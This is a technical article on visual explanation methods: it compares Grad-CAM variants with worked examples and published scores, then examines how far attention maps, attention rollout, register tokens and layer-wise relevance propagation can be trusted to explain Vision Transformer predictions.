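HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero. However, it made the opposite error by leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank in its heatmaps, although only the bottom 24% was hidden from the model. The pixels in between can still affect the prediction through cells higher up the image, whose receptive fields extend down to them. HiResCAM assigns contributions to cells correctly, but drawing each cell over its own square of the photograph misplaces some of the evidence.

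The mask is an extreme case, since ordinary training rarely sets whole blocks of weights to zero. A ResNet couldn't have such a blind strip at its last layer, because average pooling gives every position equal weight.

### A heatmap doesn't show how strong the evidence is

Replacing the average gradient does nothing about the final rescaling, which removes any sign of how much support for a class there is.

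VGG-16 classified the altered photograph of a dog as an airliner. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, the alteration lowered the probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the heatmap for that class still highlighted the dog. They interpret this as robustness, but the heatmap would look much the same whether the network had strong evidence for a dog or hardly any.

We can't tell from the probabilities alone which of these readings is correct. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ beside one of 0.9999 means that the "boxer" logit was about 46 lower than the "airliner" logit. The alteration could have produced this gap mainly by raising the "airliner" logit, leaving the evidence for the dog almost unchanged. In that case the heatmap would accurately represent the "boxer" logit, but explaining the mistake would require a map for "airliner" or for the difference between the two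 logits.

A simple precaution is to label each heatmap with the logit, the probability and the map's maximum before rescaling. When comparing classes, one can also draw their maps on the same scale.

### Other ways to weight the channels

Several well-known variants of Grad-CAM still use one weight per channel but compute it differently. None of them can correct the averaging fault. In the example with two cells, any single weight multiplies both values in (3, 3) by the same number, so they stay equal.

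Grad-CAM++ addresses a different problem. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, observed that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when a photograph contains several of the same class, or highlights only parts of one. If a channel's gradient is positive in just a few cells, averaging over the whole map gives the channel a small weight, so a small second dog can fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each one a coefficient c:

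wₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i,j) · ReLU(gₖ(i,j)), where cₖ(i,j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i,j) · Sₖ)

Here g is the gradient of the logit at that position and Sₖ is the sum of the channel's activations.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that the Grad-CAM++ coefficients are badly derived and make little difference. The derivation starts with far fewer equations than unknowns, one per class, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation then treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held constant, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x.

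In practice, g · S is usually small compared with 2. Lerma and Lucas found that the coefficients in VGG-16 were mostly close to 0.5 across 10,000 photographs, and rescaling removes such a constant factor. They also multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how much of the correct class's probability remained. Grad-CAM++ retained 1.24 times as much as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM with only positive gradients retained 1.16 times as much. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping negative gradients. The test also favours broad heatmaps, which leave more of the photograph visible.

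Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes. Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) enlarges each channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it. The class score for this masked image, minus the score for a baseline image, determines the channel's weight. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' version, these differences also pass through a softmax, which makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class.

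Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero and measures the relative fall in the score:

wₖ = (y − yₖ) / y

where yₖ is the score without channel k. This measures a real intervention, but combining the weights with the feature maps introduces a distortion. In the cat example from the previous section, the two channels contributed 2 and −0.5 to a logit of 1.5. Their weights are therefore 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 and −0.5 / 1.5 = −0.33. Multiplying by the activations, 4 and 2, gives 5.33 and −0.67. The ratio is now 8 to 1, although the contributions had a ratio of 4 to 1. The fall in the score already reflects how active a channel is, and the method then multiplies by the activation again.

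Both methods need a lot of computation because they run the network, or at least its later layers, once for every channel. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) puts the number at hundreds or even thousands of forward passes per image. The last layer of ResNet-50 would require 2,048.

### Finer grids and finer distinctions

LayerCAM, from 2021, produces usable heatmaps from earlier layers, which have finer grids. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as weighting each activation by the gradient at the same position, as HiResCAM does, but keeping only positive gradients. For the three two-cell models, it would give (3, 3), (6, 0) and (9, 0), so it avoids the averaging fault.

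However, LayerCAM discards negative evidence before adding up the channels. If one channel adds 2 at some position and another subtracts 5, HiResCAM gives −3 and LayerCAM gives 2, so a region that lowers the score overall can look bright in LayerCAM's map. This may be why LayerCAM's maps hardly changed when *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) replaced a trained classifier's final weights with random ones. The maps before and after had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM.

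Finer-CAM changes the question instead of the weighting. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, noticed that heatmaps for similar species look almost the same. A blue grosbeak and a grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the wings, so the blue body raises both logits and dominates both maps. Finer-CAM subtracts part of the similar class's logit y_d from that of the target class y_c before computing gradients, which gives the channel weights

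αₖ(c) − γ · αₖ(d)

where α is the ordinary Grad-CAM weight. The user can set γ anywhere from 0, which gives plain Grad-CAM, upwards. The default is 0.6, and the method averages over the three most similar classes.

In the cat and dog example, the ordinary "dog" map was 2 at the top left, which supported both classes equally, and 0.5 at the bottom right, which supported only "dog". Subtracting the full "cat" logit (γ = 1) leaves 0 and 1, so only the distinguishing region remains. With the default γ = 0.6, both values are 0.8. This reduces shared evidence without removing it, so a bright area may still have little to do with the difference between the classes.

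Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM by hiding the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measuring how much more the target class's probability fell than the most similar class's. On photographs of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. Deletion scores, which measure only the target class, were almost equal at 0.076 and 0.079. Finer-CAM is designed to find what distinguishes similar classes, and its advantage appears mainly on the measure that compares them.

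Each method in the table multiplies the listed weight by the activation and adds up the results across channels. The last column gives the scores Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured for the hidden strip in the joined photographs. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Weight | Cost compared with Grad-CAM | Fault it addresses | Score in hidden strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the channel | – | – | 22.7 |
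| HiResCAM | Gradient at each position | Same | Averaging over positions | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | About the same | Missed objects and partial coverage | 28.8 |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each position | Same | Coarse grid | Not tested |
| Score-CAM | Class score for the masked image | One forward pass per channel | Dependence on gradients | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in score without the channel | One forward pass per channel | Dependence on gradients | 21.0 |
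| Finer-CAM | Average gradient of a difference between logits | About the same | Similar maps for similar classes | Not tested |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM in the hidden strip, although they need more computation. Grad-CAM++ did worse. LayerCAM would also score zero at this layer because the gradients there are zero.

### Combining layers and methods

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as two ends of a scale. They arrange the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then use singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. Each pattern combines one spatial profile with one set of channel weights. HiResCAM keeps the whole table, while Grad-CAM keeps one pattern and forces its spatial profile to be flat. Their own method,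 SVD-Fusion CAM, keeps one to three patterns with the spatial profiles found in the data.

The SVD-Fusion CAM paper proves that the best single pattern never approximates the gradients worse than Grad-CAM does. HiResCAM has no error by the same measure, so the proof gives no reason to prefer SVD-Fusion CAM to HiResCAM. The argument for SVD-Fusion CAM is that it locates objects better. In brain scans of 859 tumours, the heatmap's brightest point lay inside the tumour in 43.3% of cases for SVD-Fusion CAM, 25.4% for HiResCAM and 19.9% for Grad-CAM.

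Much of this gain comes from adding a layer with a finer grid. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or about 0.9 cells of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid (0.0141 × 64). No choice of weights can locate a tumour within a single cell. For these tumours, Grad-CAM's brightest point was correct in 1.3% of cases. Adding a 30 by 30 layer raised SVD-Fusion CAM's rate from 7.3% to 27.7%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object should cover at least about four cells of the last grid for that layer to be enough on its own, which a user can check before computing any heatmap.

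Better localisation didn't always mean greater faithfulness. On the brain scans, the version with two layers had a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.510 against 0.465), though it did better when the test restored pixels instead of removing them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the deletion test, because scans with missing tissue don't resemble anything in the training data. They may be right, but the two-layer version's advantage in faithfulness is still unproven.

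Other methods combine existing maps. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), for instance, merges Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. This requires Score-CAM's extra computation, and because both methods use one weight per channel, the combination has no obvious protection against the averaging fault.

### The case for still using Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM remains far more widely used than its successors. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) reports that the original paper had 31,032 citations in July 2025, compared with 3,748 for Grad-CAM++, 1,410 for Score-CAM and 174 for HiResCAM. Wide use doesn't show that Grad-CAM is accurate, but there are sound reasons to keep using it.

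Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes no error at the last layer of any network that ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, because the gradients there are the same at every position. Many common CNNs have this design. This holds only if the feature maps are the ones that go into the pooling step. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which normally end in average pooling too, but took the maps before the last nonlinear step. The gradients then differed between positions, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produced different heatmaps.

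Speed is another reason to use Grad-CAM. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still recommends gradient and activation maps for quick inspection and debugging, because they need only a few backward passes. In a comparison by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Grad-CAM took 0.9 seconds per image and Score-CAM took 7.5. Speed favors Grad-CAM over Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, but not over HiResCAM, which is just as fast.

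The more elaborate methods are also not reliably better than Grad-CAM. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.081, compared with 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for removing pixels in random order (lower is better). *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, also found Grad-CAM more faithful than Grad-CAM++, whereas Lerma and Lucas found the opposite on ordinary photographs. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that rankings of these methods change with the network and its settings, although Score-CAM did better than most.

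Even HiResCAM has only a modest measured advantage over Grad-CAM on networks that weren't built to expose Grad-CAM's fault. On PASCAL VOC, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found deletion scores of 0.341 for HiResCAM and 0.361 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. The spread of Grad-CAM's heatmaps can help when the task is to find or outline objects, as the overlap with human outlines showed.

HiResCAM is the better default for explaining a prediction when a network has a single fully connected layer without pooling, because it is exact for that design and takes no extra computation. When a network has several fully connected layers, computing both the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the same backward pass is worthwhile. A region that is bright in one map and dark in the other is a good candidate for a direct test, such as covering it and running the network again.

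## What attention maps show about a Transformer

CAM, Grad-CAM and their variants start from feature maps. A Transformer also has attention weights, which look like a ready-made explanation because software can save them during a forward pass and draw them over the image without computing gradients.

### One row of one table

A raw attention map comes from one layer, one attention head and one query token. To draw the CLS token's map in ViT-B/16, software takes the CLS row of a head's attention table, drops the token's weight on itself and arranges the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes this map as showing where the CLS token "looks".

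The 144 heads of ViT-B/16 produce 28,368 such maps for a single photograph, so published pictures usually show a summary. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) averages the CLS token's weights in the last layer over all heads. For Swin, which has no CLS token, it also averages over the querying tokens. An average can hide a head that behaves differently. If one head puts 0.8 of its weight on a cat's face and the other eleven each put 0.02 there, the average is 0.085.

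In the last layer, the CLS row is the natural one to plot. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so the other 196 rows of that layer's attention tables don't affect the prediction. In earlier layers every row can matter, because patches exchange information that the CLS token can use in later layers.

### What the weights leave out

A head's output for token i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i puts on token j, and vⱼ is token j's value vector. The map shows the weights but not the values. Suppose the CLS token puts 0.9 on patch 1 and 0.1 on patch 2, and the value vectors are (0, 0) and (10, 0). The output is

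0.9 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (10, 0) = (1, 0)

All of it comes from patch 2, although patch 1 looks nine times as bright.

Patch 1 still affects the result because the weights must sum to 1, so its weight of 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for patch 2. If we removed patch 1 before the softmax, patch 2's weight would rise to 1 and the output would become (10, 0). A bright patch may therefore supply information or only reduce what other patches contribute, and the map looks the same in both cases.

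*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes multiplying each token's transformed vector by its attention weight and measuring the length of the result. In the example, this gives 0 for patch 1 and 1 for patch 2. This method accounts for the values but covers only the attention step. If the CLS token was already (100, 0), the residual connection makes it (101, 0), so the head hardly changes it, even if the map looks sharp. The feed-forward network and later layers can then amplify or cancel the change.

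Attention maps also don't depend on which class is being explained. The network computes the attention weights before the classifier applies its own weights for each class, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. Suppose the classifier received the output (1, 0) directly and its weights were (2, 0) for "cat" and (−3, 0) for "dog". Patch 2 would then add 2 to the "cat" logit and subtract 3 from the "dog" logit. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't represent evidence against a class.

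### Attention rollout

Each layer mixes information between tokens, so a high attention weight on patch 1's token in the last layer may reflect information that came from patch 2. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout for text models to trace the weights back to the original input.

1. Average the attention tables of all the heads in a layer, which gives one table W.
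2. Account for the residual connection. If V holds the tokens and we ignore the value matrices, the layer computes V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the table in which every token puts all its weight on itself. Halving this makes each row sum to 1 again: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the tables of all the layers, with the last layer on the left: R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁.
4. Draw the CLS row of R as a heatmap.

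The multiplication follows every path from an input token to the CLS token, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results.

Suppose a ViT has two layers and its input is a CLS token and two patches. Each row lists the weights on the CLS token, patch 1 and patch 2.

| Querying token in layer 1 | Attention weights | With half the weight on the residual |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
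| Patch 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Patch 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In layer 2 the CLS token attends only to patch 1, so its row is (0, 1, 0), or (0.5, 0.5, 0) with the residual. Rollout combines the first two rows of layer 1 in these proportions:

0.5 × (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) + 0.5 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.25, 0.375, 0.375)

Patch 2 has the same weight as patch 1, 0.375, although the raw map of layer 2 gives it zero. Of that 0.375, 0.125 comes from the CLS token attending directly to patch 2 in layer 1, and 0.25 comes through patch 1.

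This tie depends on assuming that the residual carries exactly half the weight. Without the residual, rollout would put all the weight on patch 2, giving (0, 0, 1). If the residual carried 80%, patch 1 would get 0.24 and patch 2 would get 0.12. In a real network, the residual's share depends on the sizes of the vectors that each layer adds together, which vary between tokens and layers.

Rollout gives the same heatmap for every class because its formula contains only attention matrices. Replacing the classification head's weights with random numbers would not change the heatmap. Methods such as the one in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) use gradients to produce class-specific heatmaps. Some software calls gradient-weighted attention "Grad-CAM".

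Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Raw attention in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, while rollout over all six layers had 0.71. But raw attention in the first layer, where information from different words has not yet mixed, reached 0.69. On a pretrained model that classifies sentiment, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

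The paper that introduced rollout also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from each word to the CLS token. Attention flow did about as well as rollout in the verb test (0.70), but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Doubling the tokens therefore multiplies the computation by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

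In a deep network, rollout can also produce nearly the same map for every token. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows of R. For the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.1. When the coefficient is close to zero, all the rows are nearly the same, so the map for the CLS token looks much like the map for any other token.

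In Transformers that predicted people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows of the attention rollout matrix grew more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues stress that this convergence is not evidence of learning, since multiplying attention matrices can produce it whatever the task. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as a faithful explanation of the prediction. Anyone using rollout on a ViT can check for this convergence by comparing the CLS row with the row of a background patch.

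### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first debated attention as an explanation in work on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. These networks read each text in both directions, then a single attention layer passed a weighted average of the resulting vectors to a classifier. Such models are simpler than a Transformer, which has many attention layers.

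Jain and Wallace assumed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of each word's importance. It used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare the weights with gradients and with the change in output when each word was left out. Average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. The gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

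The two models may differ because the vector at a word's position in a recurrent network also contains information about other words, so attention to that vector isn't attention to that word alone. The same problem arises in a Transformer after the first layer. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor leaving words out is a gold standard, and that many unimportant words can add noise to the rankings. The experiment therefore shows that the measures disagree, but it doesn't establish which is right.

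To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output little, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. They argue that a heatmap showing "waste" as the reason is therefore misleading. The exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

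Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained component computes the weights from the text, and Jain and Wallace had replaced its output with numbers that a trained model might never produce. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. If a program gets 6 by adding 3 and 3, that is still how it got 6, even though 5 + 1 gives the same result. With two classes and an average of 179 words per film review, many sets of weights will give the same output.

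Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Attention hardly contributes to performance on this task, so shuffling the learned weights reveals little. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

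They then trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked on several tasks, although the weights differed less than in the text-by-text search. To test whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they gave each set to a simpler model that processed every word without its context. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

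| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia records, the original weights were much more useful than the alternatives. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that contain some information about which words matter for the task. But this test measures how much the weights help a different model. It doesn't show that the original model's prediction for a particular text depended on the highlighted words, which is what faithfulness requires.

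Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation, but they see less of a problem if the aim is a plausible one. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) questions their method, objecting that a model trained to copy every prediction, including the mistakes, has little freedom to find different attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training failed to produce different weights. How freely attention can vary therefore depends on the task.

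These experiments show that neither a sharp map nor a correct prediction is enough to establish that the highlighted parts mattered. None of them tested a ViT, so they don't show how often its attention maps mislead. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the debate led researchers to intervene on attention heads directly. Li and colleagues did this in a ViT when they removed single heads and traced the misclassified overskirt to a fence.

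### Bright spots on empty background

Another problem with the attention maps of ViTs is that they often show a few very bright spots on sky, walls or other uniform areas. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these spots to patch tokens with an unusually large norm. A token's norm is the length of its vector, so a token (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" mainly focuses on the largest version of DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels. Most of its patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, roughly ten times that of ordinary tokens. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They tended to occur where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, so the network could discard the patch's content without losing much information.

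To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. A model that predicted a patch's position was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But a classifier that identified the aircraft model in a photograph was right 17.1% of the time from a normal token and 79.1% from an outlier. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

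Their remedy is to add register tokens, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch. The network can use them during its calculation and discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the outliers among the patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. One register was enough, but the team used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The effect was much larger on LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patches. With DINOv2, LOST's success rate on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

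The OpenCLIP result is a real example of high attention with a small value. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on that model's value vectors, and the outliers were visible in its queries and keys but not in its values. The matrix that computes the values seems to filter out the outliers. A bright spot in OpenCLIP's attention map may therefore contribute little to the head's output, like the patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero.

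An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention from many other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) formally defines one as a position that receives an attention weight of at least 1 − ε from every querying token in a chosen set. With ε = 0.1, each of these tokens gives the sink a weight of at least 0.9. By design, the definition does not specify whether the sink passes on information or suppresses the contribution of other tokens.

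### Moving the bright spots

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found how the outliers arise. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten units are consistently very active on outlier patches. The researchers copied the highest activation of each such unit to a patch they chose and set the unit to zero at every other patch. The high norm and the CLS token's attention moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart.

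Jiang and colleagues then moved the outliers out of the image and into one extra token that started as a vector of zeros. This works on existing models without retraining. LOST's success rate with a DINOv2 model rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% for a version trained with registers. For a large OpenCLIP model, the edit left ImageNet accuracy at 76.4%, so an attention map can change noticeably while the model classifies images equally well. The outliers do have a function, though. Switching off the units that produce the outliers, instead of moving their activity, lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%.

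In another experiment, they used photographs of objects with a misleading word written on top, which caused CLIP to choose the wrong class in 50.5% of cases. Moving the outliers onto the patches that contained the word reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the word's pixels (7.6%). The outliers had erased the word from the calculation, even though a bright spot on a word would normally suggest that the model relied on it.

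*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that answer questions about images. Removing a sink from the image changed the attention map but hardly affected the answers. In the models with full attention, the freed weight went to another sink in the text, not to the object in question.

### How general the outliers are

Model size alone doesn't determine which models have outliers, and the pattern is less clear than the first results suggested. Among DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes, but they also saw them in smaller models from other families. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared two OpenCLIP models and found that the smaller one had token norms at least as extreme as the larger one's. In Swin, high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image, so a bright area there is less likely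 to be this kind of artefact.

They also point out that an attention map can have bright spots where the norms look normal, as in the large DINOv2 model (the second largest). The choice of layer may explain part of this. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the last layer, and Jiang and colleagues found that in a DINOv2 model of this size, the largest norms are high in the preceding layers but shrink at the last one. Checking norms only at the output can therefore miss outliers.

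Why the outliers form is also unsettled. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* tracked them through the layers of the largest DINOv2 model. The affected patches began to draw heavily on the CLS token in layer 12, but their norms rose only from layer 17. This suggests that they first receive information about the whole image from the CLS token and later become outliers, although the order alone doesn't prove that the first causes the second.

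Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose instead that outliers mainly hold texture and background. They trained sparse autoencoders on register and outlier tokens and removed the five most active features of each. This lowered the similarity to the model's original output by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for outliers.

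The study by Varma and colleagues is weak evidence about true outliers because it used the small DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found none. It selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, and every model has such tokens. Removing the five least active register features did almost as much damage (47.05%), so the large effect is little evidence of what the individual features represent.

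### What a clean map can still hide

Registers move attention sinks from background patches to the added tokens rather than removing them, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Many models also lack registers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that the released versions of SigLIP2, a widely used model trained on images and text, have no trained registers and have severe outliers. Adding an untrained register helped, but some outliers remained until the researchers repeated the procedure.

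Even a smooth attention map can misrepresent where a prediction came from. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe, 2025) shows that in large ViTs with registers, the model's description of the whole image depends mostly on information from the register tokens. The usual assumption is that this description is an average of the patches, weighted by the CLS token's attention. The attention map over the patches looks cleaner in these models, but it doesn't accurately show how they combine local information.

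Rescaling an attention map's colours makes it harder to notice weight that falls outside the image patches. If the CLS token puts 0.7 of its weight on registers and 0.3 on patches, a map that draws only the patches and stretches their colours to the full range will seem to show all of the weight. Printing the patches' total weight beside the map would show how much of the row the map leaves out.

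## Tracing a Transformer's prediction back to image patches

Attention maps and rollout leave out the value vectors and the classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the whole network, working backwards from one class's logit. It divides the logit among the activations of the last layer, then divides each activation's share among the activations of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the pixels. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Bach and others designed LRP in 2015 to calculate how much single pixels contribute to an image classifier's prediction. The 2019 paper adapted LRP to measure the importance of attention heads in Transformers.

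### Sharing out the logit

An activation's share of the logit is its relevance, R. Suppose a layer computes each output zⱼ as a weighted sum of its inputs xᵢ. The basic rule for passing relevance back is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ xᵢ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The ε-rule divides each output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Its name comes from the tiny number ε that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

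For example, suppose a logit is 2a − b, with a = 3 and b = 2. The two contributions are 6 and −2, so the logit is 4. The rule assigns a relevance of (6 / 4) × 4 = 6 to a and (−2 / 4) × 4 = −2 to b.

Suppose that a = p + q and b = q, where p = 1 comes from one image patch and q = 2 from another. The 6 that belongs to a splits into 2 for p and 4 for q. The −2 that belongs to b goes to q. The first patch gets 2 and the second gets 4 − 2 = 2, which again add up to the logit.

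*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the conservation principle, meaning that the contributions in each layer add up to the logit. Conservation gives the numbers in a heatmap a definite unit, which Grad-CAM's rescaled values lack. It does not guarantee that the heatmap is faithful, since assigning the whole logit to one corner pixel would also satisfy it.

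### Where the rule breaks in a Transformer

The basic rule suits weighted sums, but a Transformer also contains other operations, such as softmax, which returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. With three inputs of zero, each output is 1/3, but the inputs contribute nothing, so the rule has no proportions for dividing that output among them. If a rule assigns relevance to a zero input anyway, the next step divides by a number close to zero. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested two such rules on the language model LLaMA 2. Relevances reached about 10¹⁵, whereas two more stable methods kept them between −4 and 4.

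Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which are activations, but the basic rule applies only when one factor is a fixed weight. If each factor in 2 × 3 = 6 is treated as fixed in turn, the 2 and the 3 each receive a relevance of 6, so the total doubles from 6 to 12.

In every block, a ViT applies layer normalisation to each token, subtracting the mean of the token's values and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged, so gradients attribute nothing to the token's overall size. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that a simple linear approximation loses more than 99% of the relevance at this step. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations.

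A residual connection adds a block's input to its correction. Splitting relevance in proportion to these two terms keeps the total correct, but the shares can become enormous when the terms nearly cancel. If the input is 1,000 and the correction is −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. Small errors in such large shares can outweigh the rest of the heatmap.

### Combining relevance with attention gradients

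In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf use LRP to weight the attention tables before multiplying them together.

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and the other classes 0. Propagate this back to every attention table, keeping only positive contributions in layers with learned weights. At products and residual connections, rescale the two branches so that their totals are positive and add up to the incoming relevance. In the example with 1,000 and −999, each branch gets about 0.5.
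2. Compute the gradient of the class's score with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient. Set negative results to zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity table to account for the residual connection, as in rollout.
5. Multiply the tables of all the layers and draw the CLS token's row as a heatmap, also as in rollout.

Chefer and colleagues tested this on ViT-Base with the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. They removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% removal. A low area is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because accuracy should fall quickly, and a high area is better when the least relevant are removed first. They also compared the heatmaps with outlines of objects in 4,276 labelled images.

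| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Mean IoU with outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM on last-layer attention | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
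| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |

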